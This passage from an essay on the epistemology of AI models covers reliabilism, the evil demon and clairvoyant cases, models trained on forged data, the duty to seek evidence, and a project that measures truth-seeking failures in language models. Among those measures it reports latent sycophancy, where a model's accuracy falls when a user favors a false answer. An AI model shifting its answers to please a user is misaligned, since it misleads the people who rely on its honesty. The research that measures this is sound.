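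The results show that a plausible explanation of a success can be wrong about its cause, at least in these two tasks. Even the 72% is uncertain, because when Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, its average success rate on the programs was 33.3% at best and 20.0% with the longest history. He doesn't explain why these figures are so much lower. He also assumed coherence without measuring it, because the model had to answer in a structured format.

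### The new evil demon

Goldman's reliabilism, introduced in 1979, makes truth more central. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, credits the theory with classifying familiar cases correctly. For example, it counts beliefs from perception and memory as justified because these processes are usually accurate, and rejects beliefs from wishful thinking and guesswork because these are not.

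Most reliabilists try to explain justification or knowledge, but Sosis and Bishop describe a reliabilist theory of rationality, on which reasoning is rational if it tends to produce mostly true beliefs. This theory can allow contradictions. For example, in the 19th century, Newton's theory conflicted with observations of Mercury's orbit. If reliable methods had produced both the theory and the observations, a reliabilist could accept both.

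The best-known objection to reliabilism is the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen devised and first published with Lehrer in 1983. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, presents it with two characters. Norma is walking around a park, and her beliefs about what she sees are mostly true. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her. She can't detect the deception, and nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. The argument is:

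1. Vicki has the same experiences as Norma and reasons from them in the same way.
2. If one person is rational, anyone who reasons in the same way from the same experiences is also rational.
3. Norma is rational.
4. Vicki's way of forming beliefs is unreliable in her situation.

So a rational believer doesn't need a reliable way of forming beliefs. Most philosophers who discuss the case find this verdict on Vicki plausible, and it supports tying rationality to evidence.

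Some reliabilists accept that Vicki is unreliable and deny that her beliefs are justified. In their view, justification is a good route to truth and knowledge, and her beliefs have no chance of being true. Graham notes that they usually still grant that she is rational. This reply may save reliabilism about justification, but it grants that Vicki is rational, which is all the two-part definition needs.

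Others say that Vicki is merely blameless, like a driver who goes 61 in a 60 zone while a faulty speedometer shows 59. Beddor replies, persuasively, that the driver ought to have been going slower, but it is hard to say what Vicki ought to believe instead. She has no reason to deny that there is a tree in front of her, or even to suspend judgment.

Another strategy is to assess reliability outside Vicki's own situation. In 1986, Goldman proposed that a process must be reliable in "normal worlds", possible worlds that match our general beliefs about the actual one. Vision passes this test even when Vicki uses it. But Goldman abandoned the proposal two years later, partly because it was unclear which general beliefs should count. Graham adds that those beliefs probably contain contradictions, in which case no world matches them and nobody is ever justified.

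Requiring reliability in the actual world doesn't work either. Goldman discusses an example, which he credits to Cohen, of people who detect things around them through "clairvoyance waves", much as we do through light and sound. Their beliefs seem justified, although no such process is reliable in our world.

A more promising version appeals to the function of a process. The function of vision is to represent the environment accurately, so a reliabilist can say that Vicki's vision is reliable in the conditions in which it can perform that function. On one common account, vision has this function because creatures retained it for its accuracy. But if Vicki's ancestors had also always lived in vats, their vision would never have been accurate. Hers would then lack the function, and her beliefs would be unjustified even though her experience and reasoning were exactly the same.

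The two-part definition can count Vicki as rational only if "observation" includes misleading experiences, because she has successfully observed almost nothing real. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) defends the view that radically different things can serve as evidence. On this view, Norma's evidence could include facts about the park, while Vicki's could consist of how things seem to her.

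### The reliable clairvoyant

The demon case suggests that reliability isn't necessary for rationality, and a case that BonJour published in 1980 suggests that it isn't sufficient. A man has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that such a power is even possible. One day the power makes him believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true, but he has no other reason to hold it. BonJour judged the belief irrational, because from the man's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Sosa's *Reliabilism and Intellectual Virtue* treats this case as the mirror image of the demon case.

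The verdict would change if the man had kept a diary of his visions and found that 48 of the first 50 were correct. His power would be no more reliable than before, but he would now have evidence of its reliability. The people with clairvoyance waves seem different for the same reason, if we imagine that they have spent their lives checking what they detect against what they later find.

The model with the typed table resembles the clairvoyant if it never received the records. Its forecasts will be good as long as the weather follows the old pattern, but it has no evidence for them. Reliabilists might object that typing in an arbitrary table is generally an unreliable way to get forecasts, though consulting this particular table is very reliable. Whether the process counts as reliable depends on how broadly we describe it, and reliabilists have no agreed way of choosing a description. Philosophers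 call this the generality problem.

Reliability therefore seems to be a condition for knowledge, not for rationality. It still matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a model's forecasts.

### A model trained on misleading data

Suppose someone forges the weather record to match the swapped model's credences before another model learns from it. That model will have the same credences as the swapped model, but it will have followed its evidence, whereas the swapped model ignored its own. If nothing in the data suggests a forgery, the model is in Vicki's position, and an evidentialist should call it rational. Most reliabilists would deny that its forecasts are justified.

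Few real data sets are as thoroughly misleading as Vicki's computer. If the model's training data had also included diaries that mentioned wet streets on supposedly dry days, the model would have had evidence against the record. Even training data that is mostly propaganda may include some of the propagandists' critics. A language model trained on such data is more like a juror who hears much more from one side than like Vicki.

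Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks when the facts can still correct such a model. Training can pass on the effects of past corrections, such as those scientists made after checking their measurements. But propagandists mostly correct their text to please an audience or follow a party line, and a model trained on that text inherits corrections that may not bring it closer to the truth. Either way, once training ends, a new mistake can be corrected only if evidence of it can reach the model or the people and tools working with it.

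Reynolds lists five conditions for detecting and repairing new mistakes. If the misled weather model had a rain gauge, they would be:

- Target access: the gauge responds to rain, and its readings reach the model.
- Detectability: the model can compare the readings with its forecasts.
- Independence: the gauge doesn't repeat the errors of the forged record.
- Attribution: a mismatch is specific enough to suggest what needs to change.
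- Effective uptake: the model can improve its forecasts in response.

A second model trained on the same forged record would not meet the independence condition, no matter how often the two models agreed. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings have drifted. If everyone ignores the reports, the only unmet condition is effective uptake, but the error remains.

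A working gauge could correct the misled model within a few weeks, just as failed forecasts could correct someone who favored the reversal model. But a model that can't represent the possibility of a forgery could never be corrected this way.

Reynolds treats reliability as a statistical matter and the ability to correct mistakes as a feature of how a system works, so a forecaster's accuracy doesn't determine how well it can correct itself. Rationality requires neither reliability nor the ability to correct mistakes, since Vicki is rational but lacks both. Reynolds hasn't tested the account on real models. It predicts, for example, that access to medical records will help a model more with questions about guidelines than with questions about a patient's current condition, which require new measurements. Reynolds accepts that the five conditions could no longer be defended as useful for prediction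 if a simpler account, based on the information available to a system, predicted the results equally well.

### Whether rationality requires looking for evidence

The definition requires a model to take into account any gauge readings it receives, but doesn't require it to get a gauge. A model could avoid contradictions and match a small body of evidence without ever being exposed to evidence that might show it was wrong. In a 1983 example from Hilary Kornblith, a young physicist who can't bear criticism pays no attention to a senior colleague's devastating objection to his paper, so he doesn't take it in and it has no effect on his beliefs.

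In "The Epistemic Duty to Seek More Evidence" (1998), Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argue that such a person violates an epistemic duty. They start from the premise that we should try to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. If our present evidence doesn't make a claim certain, we might be wrong about it, and we would find out by getting more evidence. They conclude that we have a duty to seek more evidence about every claim that is less than certain.

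The Brier scores for the weather show why accuracy favors looking. Before reading the barometer, the model forecasts rain with probability 0.36, and its expected score is 0.230. Reading the barometer first lowers the expected score to 0.129, so the model can calculate in advance that looking would probably improve its forecast. This argument doesn't work for a dogmatic model, even though such a model most needs to look. If its credence in rain is 1, its expected error is already zero, and no evidence can lower it.

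Hall and Johnson's duty is also very demanding, because almost everything we believe is less than certain. In "The Epistemic and the Zetetic" (2020), where "zetetic" means "to do with inquiry", Jane Friedman defends a more limited requirement that anyone who wants to answer a question should take the necessary means to answering it. Her example is someone who stands outside Grand Central Terminal for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. The usual epistemic norms allow her to spend that hour learning about the people walking past, but if she did, she would lose count. Friedman concludes that norms of inquiry conflict with the usual epistemic norms, and that epistemologists may have to revise the latter. Her example is also a problem for Hall and Johnson, since someone with a duty to investigate every uncertain claim would never finish counting the windows.

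Evidentialists reply that rationality concerns only the evidence someone has at the time. The model that hasn't read the barometer should have a credence of 0.36 in rain, even if looking would be easy, because any other credence would be a guess. Feldman argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (2000) that whether to gather more evidence is a practical or moral question. A doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for allergies may reasonably believe that the patient is not allergic, but she has still been negligent.

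This reply seems right about belief, and it is less lenient than it sounds, because knowing that one has avoided evidence is itself evidence. Kornblith's physicist presumably knows that a respected colleague objected to his paper, which should make him less confident even if he missed the details. Similarly, if a clerk reports only the days when rain followed a fall, a model that knows this can learn almost nothing from thirty reports about how often falls lead to rain. A model also gains nothing by deleting unwelcome evidence if the definition counts all the evidence it has received.

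A believer who has no idea that contrary evidence exists, and no reason to suspect it, may be a poor inquirer, perhaps through laziness, but their beliefs are still rational. For an AI system that can search the web or run experiments, we would want to judge both how it forms beliefs and how it looks for evidence, because it could do one well and the other badly.

### Defining truth-seeking by its failures

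*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* attempts to measure something closer to good inquiry. It describes truth-seeking as a language model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it acquired in training. Its example is an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained mostly on church texts. If a user asks whether Copernicus is right, the chatbot could honestly say no because the Pope disagrees. A truth-seeking chatbot would consider astronomical observations better evidence than the Pope's opinion.

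It is hard to specify when a model should challenge its beliefs, so the post identifies seven ways of failing to seek the truth and proposes measures for them.

| Failure | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion, trying too hard to be acceptable, or repeating common wisdom | Ratings by a language model acting as a judge | Correlation of 0.595 with human ratings |
| Confirmation bias | How well a model's initial credences predict the way they change | More bias went with worse forecasts and academic reviews |
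| Latent sycophancy | Accuracy when a user favors a false answer without giving reasons | Accuracy fell |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict each answer from the others | Correlated with rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer |
| Being too vague to test | How much an answer helps another model predict information from outside sources | The measure didn't work |

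The measure of confirmation bias detects violations of the martingale property, but these can have other causes. Suppose 95% of the claims to which a model gives a credence of 0.8 are true. Good evidence will then tend to raise those credences, even if the model responds to it perfectly.

The measure of inconsistency is less convincing. A model that answered "yes" to every question would be completely predictable, but it would affirm both a claim and its negation. The correlation with LMArena doesn't show that predictable answers are true either, because users may prefer answers for reasons other than accuracy.

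The seven failures also don't seem to share a single cause. Training models on one measure either didn't help or hurt their results on another about half the time. In forecasting, training for accuracy also made models more consistent, but training on the other measures didn't make their forecasts more accurate. The post presents these results as preliminary, and one of its comparisons covers only models from before mid-2024.

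None of the measures tests whether a model looks for new evidence. The project comes closest with a training method that lists the considerations in a human's answer and rewards a model for mentioning as many as possible. The method doesn't penalize the model for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The trained models improved greatly, even on other subjects and measures, but apparently because they thought of more considerations rather than weighing them better.

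It is unclear whether thinking of more considerations counts as gathering evidence or as using existing evidence. If a model would immediately recall a relevant fact when asked about it, the fact seems to be part of its evidence, and a belief that doesn't account for it is not fully rational. If the model could reach the fact only through a long chain of reasoning, failing to find it looks more like a limit on inquiry.
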